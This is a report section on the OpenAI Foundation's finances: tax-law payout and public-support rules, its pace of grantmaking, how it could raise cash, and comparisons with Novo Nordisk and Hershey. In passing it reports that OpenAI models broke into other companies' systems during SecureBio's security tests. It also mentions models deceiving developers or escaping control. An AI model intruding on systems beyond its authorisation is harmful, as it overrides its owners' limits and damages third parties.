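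After a listing, a shareholder with more than 10% of a class of shares generally has to report a sale or gift of those shares within two business days. The public could then learn on a Wednesday that the Foundation had sold $500 million of stock that Monday, but might have to wait until the end of the following year to learn who received the money.

### Whether the Foundation should disclose more

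The main reason for the Foundation to disclose more is that it would help the attorneys general supervise it. They have many other charities to watch, and they are more likely to notice a problem if journalists, researchers and rejected applicants can compare what they know. For example, if the Foundation published its grant conditions, outsiders could see whether it restricted tests of OpenAI's models more than tests of Anthropic's.

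Other funders would benefit too. A donor with $5 million for AI safety needs to know whether the Foundation has already funded a project. If the donor had to wait for the November 2027 tax return, the information would come too late to be much use. Grantees who test OpenAI's models also have a reason to want openness, because a favourable report will look suspicious if readers later discover that the OpenAI Foundation paid for it.

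There are good arguments against publishing everything. A description of a biosecurity or cybersecurity grant could point attackers to an unfixed weakness. An organisation that the Foundation publicly rejected might find it harder to raise money elsewhere, even if its proposal was only a poor fit. Staff may write less frankly about applicants if they expect the applicants to read their comments.

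Detailed explanations also take time. Open Philanthropy decided in 2016 to write less about the reasons for its grants, partly because the benefits didn't seem to justify the work. The Foundation is still small and already has trouble filling its posts, so writing a long essay on each grant would delay its giving, which many critics want to see happen faster.

Publicity could even make the directors more timid. They might quietly approve a grant to one of OpenAI's harshest critics but hesitate if the company's investors would learn of it immediately. This objection is weaker, because Schedule I would eventually reveal a US grant anyway, and a board that will fund critics only in secret is unlikely to fund them for long.

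None of these objections is a strong reason not to publish a basic list of grants, updated every three months, with each grant's recipient, amount, date and purpose. The Foundation already has to collect most of that information for its tax return. It could omit or delay the few grants whose disclosure would create a security risk, and publish their total so readers would know some were missing. The list should also include any restrictions on what a grantee may publish, because the company's interests are most likely to affect a board-approved grant through those restrictions.

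Publishing information about rejections needs more care, but the Foundation could release numbers without names. The US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, reports how many applications each of its institutes receives and how many it funds. If the Foundation did the same, and its model safety programme funded 3% of proposals while its health programme funded 30%, the attorneys general could ask why. The difference would not prove bias, because the safety proposals might have been worse. At present, nobody outside the Foundation has the numbers to make this comparison.

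## Whether anything obliges the foundation to spend, and who sets the pace

US tax law sets no minimum for how much the OpenAI Foundation must give away each year. If it were a private foundation, it would probably have to distribute about $8 billion a year, and it might have to give up control of the company. As a public charity, it is exempt from both rules, so its directors decide how quickly to turn shares into grants.

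### The payout rule for private foundations

Section 4942 of the federal tax code requires a private foundation to distribute about 5% of the value of its investments each year. Congress wanted to stop donors from taking a tax deduction for money that then sat in a foundation indefinitely. Grants and the reasonable costs of making them count towards the 5%. The foundation has until the end of the following year to distribute the money. If it distributes too little, it owes a tax of 30% of the shortfall, and a further 100% if it still does not distribute the rest.

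The Foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, so a 5% payout would be about $8.4 billion a year. The law lets a foundation leave 1.5% of its assets out of this calculation as a cash reserve, which would reduce the payout to $8.2 billion.

Because shares in a private company are hard to sell, the law lets a foundation discount their value by up to 10% if it can show that it could not sell them at full value within a reasonable time. Even if the Foundation applied the full discount to everything it owns, it would have to pay out about $7.4 billion. It could meet part of that by giving grantees shares instead of cash.

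### The cap on owning a business

Under section 4943, a private foundation and its insiders together can generally hold no more than 20% of a company's voting stock, or 35% if unrelated people control the company. A foundation that goes over the limit owes a tax of 10% of the value of the excess, and 200% if it keeps the excess after that. It usually has five years to dispose of a business it received as a gift.

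The IRS could treat the Foundation as holding all of the company's voting stock, even though its stake of 22% to 26% looks only slightly too large. Treasury regulations normally measure voting stock by the power to elect directors, and only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, through its Class N stock. The IRS could therefore take this view even if the Foundation sold most of its ordinary shares. To comply, the Foundation would have to give up the Class N stock or share the power to appoint directors with others.

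Making the OpenAI Foundation follow private foundation rules, as some critics want, could lead to more grants but leave OpenAI without a charity in control.

Congress created an exception in 2018 for foundations that hold all of a company's voting stock and receive all its profits. The exception also requires that most of the foundation's directors not be directors or officers of the company. The OpenAI Foundation would not meet the profit requirement, because other investors own most of the company's ordinary shares. It would also not meet the board requirement, because nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board.

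OpenAI might have a defence against both the payout rule and the cap, because neither covers a business whose work is related to the foundation's charitable purpose in some way other than funding it. Since the company and the Foundation have the same mission, OpenAI could argue that building and selling AI is charitable work. The IRS would probably resist, because the company sells subscriptions much as its commercial rivals do. If OpenAI won, the Foundation could keep control, but its stake would drop out of the 5% calculation and the required payout would be tiny.

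### How the Foundation remains a public charity

In its return for 2024, OpenAI relied on the public support test, one of several ways a charity can avoid private foundation status. The test compares public support with total support (gifts, interest, dividends and similar income) over five years. Each private donor's gifts count as public support only up to 2% of total support, while gifts from governments and most other public charities count in full.

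OpenAI's result of 86.75% was far above the one-third minimum, but the yearly figures in the return show how little money it depends on:

| Year | Gifts | Interest, dividends and similar income |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $2,661,461 | $96,633 |
| 2021 | $3,066 | $8,662 |
| 2022 | $1,611 | $42,874 |
| 2023 | $5,023,159 | $340,089 |
| 2024 | $4,433 | $686,838 |

Nearly all the gifts arrived in 2020 and 2023. The 2% limit was about $177,000 per donor, and OpenAI reported no gifts over the limit that it had to exclude. So most of the money came either from governments or other public charities, or from dozens of private donors.

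The five-year period moves forward each year, so the 2020 gifts drop out of the calculation for 2025 and the 2023 gifts drop out for 2028. From then on, only $4,433 of the gifts in the table would count.

The Foundation could fail the test sooner if it started holding a lot of cash. Without new gifts, about $9 million of interest and dividends between 2025 and 2027 would bring its public support below a third. If it sold $500 million of shares and kept the money in the bank for a year at 4%, it would earn $20 million in interest, and its public support would fall to about 19%.

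A large gift from the company would be worse. If the company gave $1 billion, only about $20 million of it would count as public support. Together with the $5 million from 2023, that would give a result of about 2.5%:

$$\frac{5 + 20}{1{,}006} \approx 0.025$$

The Foundation can therefore best protect its status by selling shares and giving away the proceeds before they earn much interest. This gives it a small incentive to spend quickly, though it could keep its percentage up equally well by selling nothing.

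OpenAI presumably doesn't count the shares the Foundation received in October 2025 as a gift, since the nonprofit gave up its earlier interests in the company in exchange for them. If they did count as a gift from a private donor, they would far outweigh every other figure in the calculation.

A charity that fails the public support test two years in a row becomes a private foundation from the start of the second year, unless it qualifies as a public charity in some other way. It can pass with as little as 10% public support if it actively seeks donations and its other characteristics satisfy the IRS. The IRS considers, among other things, whether the board represents the broad interests of the public, which would be hard to argue for a board made up mostly of the company's directors.

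The Foundation could also become a supporting organisation, a charity that exists to help one or more other public charities. According to the tax form, one type must pay out at least 3.5% of its assets a year, or about $5.8 billion for the Foundation, and is subject to the cap on business holdings. The other types have no such payout requirement, though the cap also applies to some organisations of a second type. All supporting organisations must have close ties to the charities they support.

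The Foundation's lawyers have several ways to keep it a public charity, so the 5% rule might not force it to spend.

A much vaguer federal duty does apply. In a 1964 ruling, the IRS said a charity should do charitable work "commensurate in scope" with its financial resources. The IRS has never set a percentage and rarely enforces the duty. The Foundation could also argue that overseeing a leading AI developer is a large part of its charitable work.

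The California memorandum sets no deadline for grants either, and OpenAI declined to give the Chronicle of Philanthropy more detail about when it would pay out the $25 billion.

### The Foundation's pace so far

The table compares the Foundation's spending with a 5% payout, using the $167 billion valuation throughout. The second row converts eight months of grant commitments, which 凤凰网 reported as $1 billion, into a yearly rate.

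| | Amount per year | Share of $167 billion | Years to reach $25 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% payout | $8.4 billion | 5% | 3 |
| Commitments approved by early December 2026 | $1.5 billion | 0.9% | 17 |
| Target for the year to March 2027 | At least $1 billion | 0.6% | 25 |
| Grants in 2025 | $41 million | 0.02% | 610 |

The last column slightly overstates the Foundation's spending pace, because some of its grants go to programmes outside the $25 billion commitment.

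The 2025 figure is unfair because the Foundation received its shares only in late October. A private foundation that held them for those two months or so would have had to pay out about $1.5 billion by the end of 2026. By early December 2026 the OpenAI Foundation had paid out several hundred million dollars, so it would probably have missed even this easier target.

A new grantmaker could hardly have spent $8.4 billion well in its first year. The comparison will be more useful in later years, when the Foundation will have more staff and OpenAI can no longer explain a 0.6% payout by saying the Foundation is new.

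### Where the cash could come from

The Foundation has paid out many times the $14 million it held at the start of 2025, and OpenAI does not seem to have disclosed where the cash came from. Taylor wrote only that the restructuring had made it possible for the Foundation to "access significant resources".

Selling shares is the obvious method, and the company's shares are easier to sell than those of most private companies. Wilson (2026) reported in *AI liquidity* that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had sold $14 billion of shares through tender offers, in which buyers agree to purchase existing shares at a set price. The investment firm Thrive Capital was selling part of its OpenAI stake in August 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Thrive Capital's first investor letter shows how completely OpenAI has come to define it*.

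These sales weaken the argument that the Foundation's wealth exists only on paper. It could probably have raised $1 billion in 2026 without much trouble. Raising $8.4 billion every year would be much harder, since that is more than half the combined amount that staff at both companies cashed out. The Foundation may also need the company's permission to sell, as shareholders in private companies often do.

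Dividends would be a very inefficient source of cash for the Foundation. Companies normally pay the same dividend on every ordinary share, and the Foundation holds 26% of the shares, so the company would have to pay out about $3.8 billion in total for the Foundation to receive $1 billion. The company is also losing money and spending heavily on data centres, so a dividend is unlikely soon.

The company could give the Foundation money directly. This would be quick and let the Foundation keep all its shares, but other shareholders would bear about three quarters of the cost and might object. The Foundation would also have to ask the company each time it needed more, and relying on those yearly gifts would make it harder to fund the company's critics.

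Borrowing against the shares would let the Foundation make grants now and sell later. A $1 billion loan would be small compared with its stake. But the Foundation would have to pay interest, and if the share price collapsed, the lender could demand repayment when selling shares would raise the least.

Some grantees could take shares instead of money. A large university could hold $50 million of OpenAI stock until the company is listed, but a small laboratory that has to pay salaries next month would need cash. A group that tests OpenAI's models should not own shares whose value its findings could affect.

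### What a stock market listing would change

The listing that OpenAI filed for in June 2026 would give the Foundation a public price for its shares and many more buyers.

The Foundation might not be able to sell its shares straight away. Before a company lists, the banks managing the listing usually have existing shareholders sign a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set period, often 180 days. If OpenAI listed in June 2027 with a 180-day lock-up, the Foundation would have to wait until December. It could sell some shares earlier, in the offering itself, if OpenAI and the banks agreed. OpenAI has not published any lock-up terms.

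After that, US securities rules would limit the Foundation's ordinary market sales because it controls the company. In any three months, it could generally sell up to 1% of the company's shares or the average weekly trading volume, whichever was greater. At the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, 1% is about $8.5 billion. The Foundation could therefore sell enough in one quarter to cover a year's 5% payout, if there were enough buyers.

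Insider trading law may be a bigger obstacle. Nine of the Foundation's directors would often know things about the company that investors did not, such as how well an unreleased model performs. Shareholders in this position commonly set up a trading plan when they have no important inside information, and a broker then sells fixed amounts on the schedule they chose.

A plan of this kind would also make the Foundation's grants more predictable. If the Foundation had agreed to sell $500 million of shares every quarter, its directors would find it hard to delay a sale just because the company wanted to support its share price.

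### How dual directors' interests affect a sale

Dual directors have reasons unrelated to grants to delay selling the Foundation's shares. When the company raised $122 billion in March 2026, the Foundation could have tried to sell the same investors $1 billion of its own shares, which would have added less than 1% to the round. But that money might otherwise have gone to the company for data centres. Dual directors have to weigh that possible loss to the company against the grants the sale could fund, which directors serving only a charity would not have to do.

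A large sale could also lower the share price, partly because investors may wonder whether the controlling shareholder knows something they don't. If selling $8.4 billion of shares reduced the company's $852 billion value by 1%, shareholders would lose about $8.5 billion on paper. The Foundation, with about 22% of the shares, would bear about $1.9 billion of this and other shareholders the remaining $6.6 billion. The Foundation might accept its part of the loss in order to diversify, but the other shareholders would complain to the company's directors.

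The Foundation would keep its right to appoint company directors if it sold ordinary shares, but those directors would become easier to remove. Other shareholders can remove a limited number of directors by a two-thirds vote. While the Foundation holds 22% of the company, removal requires the votes of about 85% of the other shares. If it sold down to 10%, which would take about 12 years at 1% of the company a year, removal would require about 74%. The Foundation could still choose the replacements.

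The effect on the warrant is less clear, because OpenAI has not published the warrant's full terms. From what is known, the warrant depends on the share price, not on how many shares the Foundation keeps. The Foundation would still gain from very large growth after selling some of its ordinary shares, so the warrant gives it less reason to keep them all. But a director who hopes for the tenfold rise that the warrant requires may be reluctant to sell shares if the sale could lower the price.

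A sale is easier to examine for conflicts than a grant, because the board only has to decide how much cash it needs and when. The board could delegate that decision to Kolter and Christiano and hire an outside adviser to handle the sales. The dual directors could still warn them of a legal reason not to sell in a given month. OpenAI does not seem to have disclosed who makes these decisions now.

### The case for patience

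The Foundation's stake rose in value by about 46% in five months, from $130 billion in October 2025 to about $190 billion after the March 2026 fundraising. If the Foundation had sold $1 billion of shares in October, it would have given up about $460 million in gains.

Another argument for holding AI shares is specific to AI risk. If AI advances quickly, the dangers will probably grow and the shares may rise, so the Foundation would have the most money when the need was greatest. Some philanthropists call this mission hedging. A funder that spends slowly can also learn from its early grants, and future AI systems may make some research much cheaper.

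These are fairly good reasons for keeping a large part of the stake, but relying on growth has two problems. First, Taylor promised a fixed $25 billion, not a share of the Foundation's wealth. $25 billion was 19% of the stake in October 2025 but is only 13% of a $190 billion stake. Grantees benefit from the stake's growth only if the directors promise more. If the Foundation spent the $25 billion evenly over 25 years and inflation averaged 3%, the last billion would buy less than half as much as the first.

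Second, the shares could fall. EconoTimes reported in December 2026 that the company's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections. A charity with nearly all its wealth in one company should worry about a bad year more than an investor with many holdings, even though these figures don't mean the company is in trouble. A 50% fall would cost the Foundation about $95 billion, nearly four times its entire commitment.

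### The case for spending early on AI risk

Waiting is worthwhile only if the money grows faster than the opportunities disappear. Suppose the shares grow by a fraction *g* in a year, and a delay of one year makes the average grant less useful by a fraction *d*. Then the Foundation does more good by waiting if

$$(1 + g)(1 - d) > 1$$

If the shares grow by 20%, waiting is better unless the delay makes each dollar of grants more than about 17% less useful. Waiting could well be better for research on a slow disease such as Alzheimer's, though patients who die in the meantime would miss any benefit. It is much less likely to be better for AI safety, because a test that could have found a dangerous fault before a model's release is far less useful a year later, even if the Foundation can then pay for many more tests.

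Christiano put the risk of irreversibly losing control of AI at 15% over three years. If that estimate is roughly right, a large part of the danger will come before the Foundation, at its current pace, has spent a fifth of its $25 billion. Mission hedging would not help much in that case. The shares might rise sharply in 2028, but a laboratory needs time to recruit and train researchers, so the Foundation would have to fund it in 2026 or 2027 for it to be ready.

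Spending early can also waste money. AI safety still has relatively few experienced researchers, and a sudden increase in grants could mostly raise their salaries or support weak projects. The Foundation can limit this waste by paying for training, computing power and new organisations, and by promising several years of funding so that good people are willing to change careers.

The Foundation could also set a different pace for each programme. Spending $5 billion on AI safety over five years would take $1 billion a year, about 0.5% of a $190 billion stake, so the Foundation could fund that work early and still keep nearly all its shares.

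## AI safety money announced and AI safety money paid

Between April and early December 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced about $715 million in grants and programmes, including a little over $130 million for AI resilience. Only one organisation, a biosecurity group called SecureBio, seems to have said publicly that it received some of the resilience money.

### The ledger

The table separates commitments, awards and payments. A dash means that the announcement did not concern that stage.

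| Date | Purpose | Commitment | Award | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Community nonprofits, first round | $50 million | – | – |
| October 2025 | Health and AI resilience | $25 billion | – | – |
| December 2025 | Community nonprofits, first round | – | $40.5 million to 208 groups | Unclear |
| March 2026 | All programmes | At least $1 billion within a year | – | – |
| April 2026 | Life sciences: Alzheimer's | $100 million | Unclear | Unclear |
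| May 2026 | Jobs and the economy | $250 million | Unclear | Unclear |
| 1 June 2026 | AI resilience | More than $130 million, not yet final | – | – |
| June 2026 | Community nonprofits, first round | – | $9.5 million | Unclear |
| June 2026 | Community nonprofits, second round | $50 million | – | – |
| By August 2026 | AI resilience: detecting pathogens | – | $17.2 million to SecureBio | Unclear |
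| 15 September 2026 | Life sciences: public data | – | More than $125 million | Unclear |
| 1 October 2026 | Community nonprofits, second round | – | $50 million to 163 groups | Unclear |
| October 2026 | City services, with the Rockefeller Foundation | $50 million | None yet | – |
| December 2026 | All programmes, past eight months | $1 billion approved | Unclear | Several hundred million dollars |

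The Foundation has promised community nonprofits $100 million, but the five rows on them add up to $200 million because each round is listed twice, first as a commitment and then as awards. The Chronicle of Philanthropy dates the first commitment to July 2025, so the Foundation took about five months to award most of that round and eleven to award the rest. It awarded the whole second round within four months.

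Two of the autumn announcements were new programmes. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) introduced grants to nonprofits and universities for scientific datasets that any researcher can use. One recipient, OpenADMET, will test whether AI models can predict how the body absorbs a drug. In the other programme, the Rockefeller Foundation, a US grantmaker, is inviting cities to propose ways of using AI in public services. The programme's $50 million is the total for a partnership of two funders, so the OpenAI Foundation's share may be smaller.

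The payment column has only one figure, "several hundred million" dollars. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元* (2026), a brief on a Chinese technology news site, attributes it to the Foundation's latest tax return, but that return covers 2025, and the figure covers eight months that began around April 2026. The Foundation probably gave the figure to a reporter. If "several hundred million" means at least $200 million, at least half went to programmes other than the community fund, whose two rounds total $100 million.

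The approved total also exceeds the total announced since April by roughly $285 million. The Foundation's work on voice technology and on forecasts for small farmers may explain some of the difference, and unannounced AI resilience grants could explain some of it too.

### The AI resilience grants since June

On 1 June Zaremba wrote that the OpenAI Foundation was "working to finalize" more than $130 million in resilience grants, "to be shared publicly soon". Three weeks later Inside Philanthropy reported that the Foundation had not yet paid the grants. In early November, the ten most recent headlines on the Foundation's news page included grants for health data, cities and local newspapers, but none for AI resilience.

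The one known grant became public when its recipient, SecureBio, announced that the Foundation had given it $17.2 million, more than twice what OpenAI's nonprofit gave in total in 2024. SecureBio looks for new pathogens by reading all the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs. Most monitoring programmes test for a set list of pathogens, so they could miss one engineered to be unlike any of them.

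SecureBio takes 14 days to get from a sample to a result and plans to cut that to three within a year. It will also collect swabs in three more cities, check whether its methods miss whole classes of virus, and hire outside consultants to look for gaps an attacker could exploit.

This grant is probably part of the $130 million, though the Foundation has not confirmed it. If so, it accounts for about 13% of the total, and the remaining $113 million or so has no publicly known recipient.

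SecureBio also tests AI models, including before release, for how much they could help someone make a biological weapon. The Foundation was therefore funding an organisation that evaluates models from OpenAI, the company the Foundation controls. SecureBio said it had made clear that the grant would not influence what it says about OpenAI's models, and that the Foundation fully agreed. The money can pay only for pathogen detection. The team that tests models has its own leadership and budget, and the grant doesn't limit what any part of SecureBio may research, publish or say.

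These are good terms, better than critics of the Foundation might have expected, and SecureBio seems to have felt free to use them. In the same post, it named OpenAI as one of three companies whose models had broken into other companies' systems during security tests.

But this account comes from a grateful recipient. SecureBio writes that a system large enough to protect a country would need much more money, and the OpenAI Foundation is an obvious place to ask for it. Separate budgets protect the model testers from pressure over this grant, but SecureBio's leaders may still wonder how a harsh report on OpenAI would affect the next grant.

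### The share for model safety

The Foundation has not published how it divides the $130 million among biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and young people. An even split would give each about $32.5 million. If SecureBio's grant comes out of the total, model safety could get between zero and about $113 million.

In March the OpenAI Foundation described its model safety work as independent testing, stronger industry standards, and basic research on preventing and detecting faults. By June Zaremba had added public infrastructure for checking that companies deploy their models safely. Under either description, the Foundation could fund an outside laboratory that tests OpenAI's models, but it does not appear to have named any recipient of model safety money since the restructuring.

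Before the restructuring, model safety was most of what the nonprofit funded. Kindora's *Apply for Support for Community-Led Hackathons*, a page on a website that helps charities find funders, includes a list of OpenAI's past grants. Kindora dates the latest ones to 2025, but they add up to the $7,610,333 that OpenAI reported for 2024. They include:

- 14 grants for superalignment research, worth about $4.9 million
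- $1 million to Meridian Prime for an AI safety fund
- $333,333 to the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit

Together these come to about $6.3 million, or 82% of the year's grants. In 2025, at most about $1 million went to recipients other than community groups, so the nonprofit's giving to AI safety probably fell by more than 80% in the year it became one of the richest charities in the world.

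The Foundation could easily reverse this, since spending just 5% of the $130 million on model safety would exceed the 2024 amount. But model safety is unlikely to make up anything like 82% of its giving again, because the Foundation now has large programmes in health and jobs.

The figures also depend on what counts as AI resilience. In a footnote to the June post, Zaremba calls the economic effects of AI "part of the broader AI resilience agenda", although the Foundation runs its work on those effects as a separate programme. Resilience makes up about 18% of the $715 million announced since April if that programme is excluded, and 53% if it is included. The Foundation could therefore spend billions on job training and describe it as AI resilience spending without funding any model testing.

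Even SecureBio's grant is AI safety money only in a broad sense. Faster detection of pathogens would help if someone built one using AI, but it would help just as much in a natural pandemic. It would not stop a model from deceiving its developers or escaping their control.

### The company's own safety funding

The OpenAI company also funds outside safety research, and its announcements are easy to confuse with the Foundation's. In February 2026 the company gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a global fund for independent research, according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. In November it pledged $2 million for a scientific network that studies how AI affects children. The researchers will control their conclusions and can publish negative findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026).

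Model safety and young people are two of the Foundation's four resilience areas. On the public record, the company has put more money into outside alignment research in 2026 than the Foundation, which controls it, has.

Published sources sometimes confuse the Foundation's spending with the company's. When the Foundation made its first community awards, Bloomberg attributed the news to the company and described the awards as the largest outside philanthropic commitment the "artificial intelligence giant" had made. Kindora's profile of the nonprofit lists the Codex Open Source Fund, which appears to be a company programme.

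Company grants do not count towards the $25 billion, and the company's executives can end them when money is short. The company, unlike the Foundation, is allowed to choose grants because they help its business. If the company invests in a security start-up instead of making a grant, the money isn't charitable, because the company gets shares in return.

In its most important recent step, OpenAI announced on 16 November that it would give four groups (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) access to its models and systems so they could assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a secure workplace on site, interviews with employees, a way to settle disputes, and rules on when the assessors may publish. OpenAI does not present any of this as Foundation grants.

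Outside assessment of the company's unreleased systems is close to what the Foundation's model safety programme is meant to support. The Foundation needs the company's cooperation to give assessors access to those systems, but it could pay them a salary that doesn't depend on the company's managers. If the Foundation paid for the assessments and the company only provided access, the assessors would be in a stronger position to publish unfavourable findings.

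### Grants to critics, evaluators and policy groups

If the directors were protecting the company, they would probably fund few of its critics, attach conditions to grants for testing its models, and avoid groups that campaign for stricter AI laws. The ledger contains little evidence on any of these.

The Foundation has funded at least one critic, PICO California, through its community fund. It has funded one evaluator of OpenAI's models, SecureBio, but not for the evaluations. It does not seem to have announced a grant to any group whose main work is pressing for tougher rules on AI companies.

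The Center for AI Safety is the nearest earlier example. According to Kindora, it received $333,333 a year from the nonprofit in 2023 and 2024. In 2024 the centre's lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that OpenAI opposed. The nonprofit's tie to OpenAI evidently did not stop the payments, but they look like instalments of a three-year, $1 million grant, so the board may have approved them well before the bill existed.

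The superalignment grants are even weaker evidence, because the company was working on the same problem in 2024 and had good reason to want university researchers to help. It is much easier for a company to fund research it wants than to fund people who may embarrass it.

No applicant appears to have complained publicly that the Foundation turned down an AI safety proposal or tried to restrict what it could publish. This offers little reassurance, because Kindora reports that the Foundation's two main programmes, life sciences and AI resilience, do not hold open competitions like those for community groups or take unsolicited applications. Staff decide whom to approach, so a laboratory they never contact has no rejection letter to show a journalist and may not know that they considered it.

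The ledger also doesn't show what a different board would have done. Separate directors might have funded the same programmes in the same proportions, since health and jobs are more popular causes than AI safety, which is specialised. The low share for model safety is therefore only weak evidence that the dual directors caused it, but it is a reason to ask for the full list of grants.

### Why so little resilience money has appeared

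The Foundation may have paid grants that it hasn't disclosed. SecureBio had its award within about ten weeks of the June post, but the Foundation said nothing publicly about it for months. Other recipients may have been paid by now without writing about it. The explanations below would matter less if the Foundation had already paid most of the $130 million without publishing a list.

In September, the OpenAI Foundation described more than $125 million of life sciences grants. That programme is as new as the AI safety programme, and in August the Foundation was looking for a chief of staff for each. The most obvious explanation for the gap between the AI safety money announced and paid is that the Foundation is new and short of staff, but this seems incomplete given the life sciences grants.

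Some of that difference may be due to who was in charge. Trefethen was already an experienced grantmaker and presumably knew whom to contact. Zaremba was new to the work and might sensibly take longer to give away $130 million. When Heath interviewed him in June, Zaremba was using a memoir about the eradication of smallpox as a guide to the job.

A lack of cash explains very little of the gap between the AI safety money the Foundation has announced and what it has paid. The Foundation has found several hundred million dollars for grants this year, and a shortage would have delayed funding for Alzheimer's research as much as funding for AI safety.

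Caution is more plausible. An agreement with an organisation that tests OpenAI's models needs careful terms on independence, like those SecureBio described, and lawyers on both sides will want to read them. The staff may also worry about giving a small field more money than it can use, though that worry seems misplaced in SecureBio's case. Its laboratory could already process more than 80 samples a week but was handling far fewer because supplies cost too much, so extra money could help almost immediately. Model safety is harder to expand quickly because it depends on scarce researchers.

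Some evaluators may also not want the money, because a group that praises an OpenAI model after taking $5 million from the charity that controls OpenAI will have trouble convincing readers that its report is honest. SecureBio could put the grant in a department that doesn't test models, but a small laboratory that only tests models doesn't have that option. The Foundation's tie to the company could therefore reduce model safety grants even if every director voted for them.

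If a conflict of interest were affecting funding decisions, biosecurity and cybersecurity grants would go ahead at a normal pace, while grants to test OpenAI's models would stall or come with conditions. The only known resilience grant is for biosecurity, which fits this pattern, but one grant out of perhaps dozens could easily be for biosecurity by chance.

Newness and inexperience probably explain most of the delay so far, but that explanation will be much less convincing by June 2027, a year after Zaremba promised to share the grants soon. If the Foundation has by then named recipients in biosecurity and cybersecurity but none in model safety, it will be hard to blame a shortage of staff or cash, since that would affect all three programmes. The Foundation might still say that evaluators declined its money, which those evaluators could confirm or deny.

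## How other foundations that own companies govern their grants

Charities controlled large companies long before OpenAI existed. The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark controls the drug company Novo Nordisk. A Pennsylvania trust that funds a boarding school controls the Hershey chocolate company. The Lilly Endowment, a private foundation in Indiana, owns a large stake in the drug company Eli Lilly but does not control it.

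| | Novo Nordisk Foundation | Hershey trust | Lilly Endowment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake in the company | About 28%, with 77% of the votes | 30%, with 81% of the votes (2016) | 9.8% |
| Shared directors | The same person chairs both boards | At most three on the chocolate company's board (2013 limit) | None known |
| Who decides on grants | The board, helped by expert committees | The trustees, but the money is for one school | The board, after staff review |
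| Minimum payout | No fixed percentage | None | About 5% a year |
| Public record of grants | List of recipients | Form 990 | Form 990-PF and a yearly list |

### Novo Nordisk's change of board

Much like the OpenAI Foundation, the Novo Nordisk Foundation firmly controls a company but owns only about a quarter of it. It holds the shares through Novo Holdings, which it owns outright.

Under its statutes, the Novo Nordisk Foundation's purposes are to provide a stable basis for the Novo companies and to support science and humanitarian causes, so protecting the companies is part of its directors' job. The OpenAI Foundation's directors can protect OpenAI only as a way of serving the foundation's mission.

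By 2025 Novo Nordisk had lost its lead in weight-loss drugs to Eli Lilly, and its share price had fallen by more than half from its peak. The company's board wanted to keep its members and add a few people with new skills, while the Foundation wanted a much wider change, according to Nordic Life Science's *New members elected to Novo Nordisk’s Board of Directors*. The two sides could not agree, and on 21 October Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that seven directors, including the chair, Helge Lund, would not stand for re-election. Only Kasim Kutay, whom the company did not count as independent, and four directors elected by employees would stay.

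The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) proposed its own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of the company, to replace Lund. Shareholders elected him on 14 November. The result was expected, since the Foundation controls 77% of the votes (Asianet Newsable, *Novo Nordisk brings back former CEO to lead board*).

Sørensen said he would stay for three years at most. In a statement reposted by wallstreet-online, he also promised to attend to the interests of all shareholders. Norway's sovereign wealth fund still abstained, and CalSTRS, the California teachers' pension fund, voted against the new board, according to Particle.news' *Novo Nordisk Foundation Installs Lars Rebien Sørensen as Chair After Shareholder Vote* (2025).

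The episode weakens OpenAI's argument that a charity needs to share most of its directors with a company to control it. The Danish foundation disagreed with its company's board and replaced most of it within weeks. But the foundation then put its own chair in charge, so it evidently thought outside control was not enough in a crisis. That gives some support to OpenAI's case for sharing directors, at least for a limited time.

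Denmark's voluntary code for foundations that own businesses recommends that a foundation's directors stay off the boards of companies it controls, except wholly owned holding companies. A foundation that does otherwise has to explain why. According to Novo Holdings, Sørensen also gave up its chair, but his successor, Lars Green, is another Foundation director. OpenAI has set no end date for Taylor's role as chair of both its boards.

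The public dispute was about the company's leadership and does not seem to have involved grants. The Novo Nordisk Foundation awards much of its research money through open competitions judged by committees that include outside scientists. A director who wanted to block a study that might embarrass Novo Nordisk would have to overrule the scientists who recommended it. The OpenAI Foundation could set up similar committees for model safety, though it might struggle to find enough experts with no ties to any AI company.

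Danish law does not require foundations to pay out a set percentage each year. A foundation's board decides how much to distribute under its statutes, and a government authority supervises it. The Novo Nordisk Foundation gives away the equivalent of more than $1 billion in a typical recent year, so a company-owning foundation can make large grants without a fixed payout rule.

### Hershey's two settlements

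Milton Hershey, who founded the chocolate company, left his fortune to a school for children from poor families. The Hershey Trust Company manages the money. The trust was worth $12 billion in 2016 (DuVall, 2016, *Hershey Trust agrees to changes amid allegations of corruption*).

The same people governed the school and the trust company. Some also held paid seats on the boards of the chocolate company or a related hotel and amusement-park business. LeRoy Zimmerman, a former Pennsylvania attorney general, reportedly received about $500,000 a year from three of these boards (Nonprofit Issues, *New PA Attorney General Settles with Hershey Trust Trustees*).

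Under a 2013 settlement with the state, no more than three trustees could sit on the chocolate company's board, and no more than one on the hotel company's. Trustees would get $30,000 a year for their work at the trust, plus fees for long meetings and for chairing the board or a committee. The attorney general imposed no penalties. Robert Cavanaugh, who chaired the Hershey Trust Company, said in a company statement that the state had found no wrongdoing and that the new policies would serve the school better.

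The settlement did not hold for long. Pennsylvania's attorney general opened another investigation because of concerns that Hershey was not complying with it, according to JD Supra's *The Hershey Governance Settlement*. In July 2016 the two sides agreed on stricter terms:

- Five of the ten directors had to leave by the end of 2017. They included Cavanaugh and the two others who represented the trust on the chocolate company's board.
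- Directors could serve for ten years at most, with a possible extra year in exceptional circumstances.
- The trust had to give the attorney general 30 days' notice before electing anyone new, with a résumé that disclosed any relationship to existing directors.
- Directors of the trust company could earn no more than $110,000 a year there.

People familiar with the settlement told Fortune (2016) that the pay limit did not cover what trustees earned from the chocolate company and other affiliates. A trustee could therefore still have a financial reason to want a seat on the company's board and to stay on good terms with its managers.

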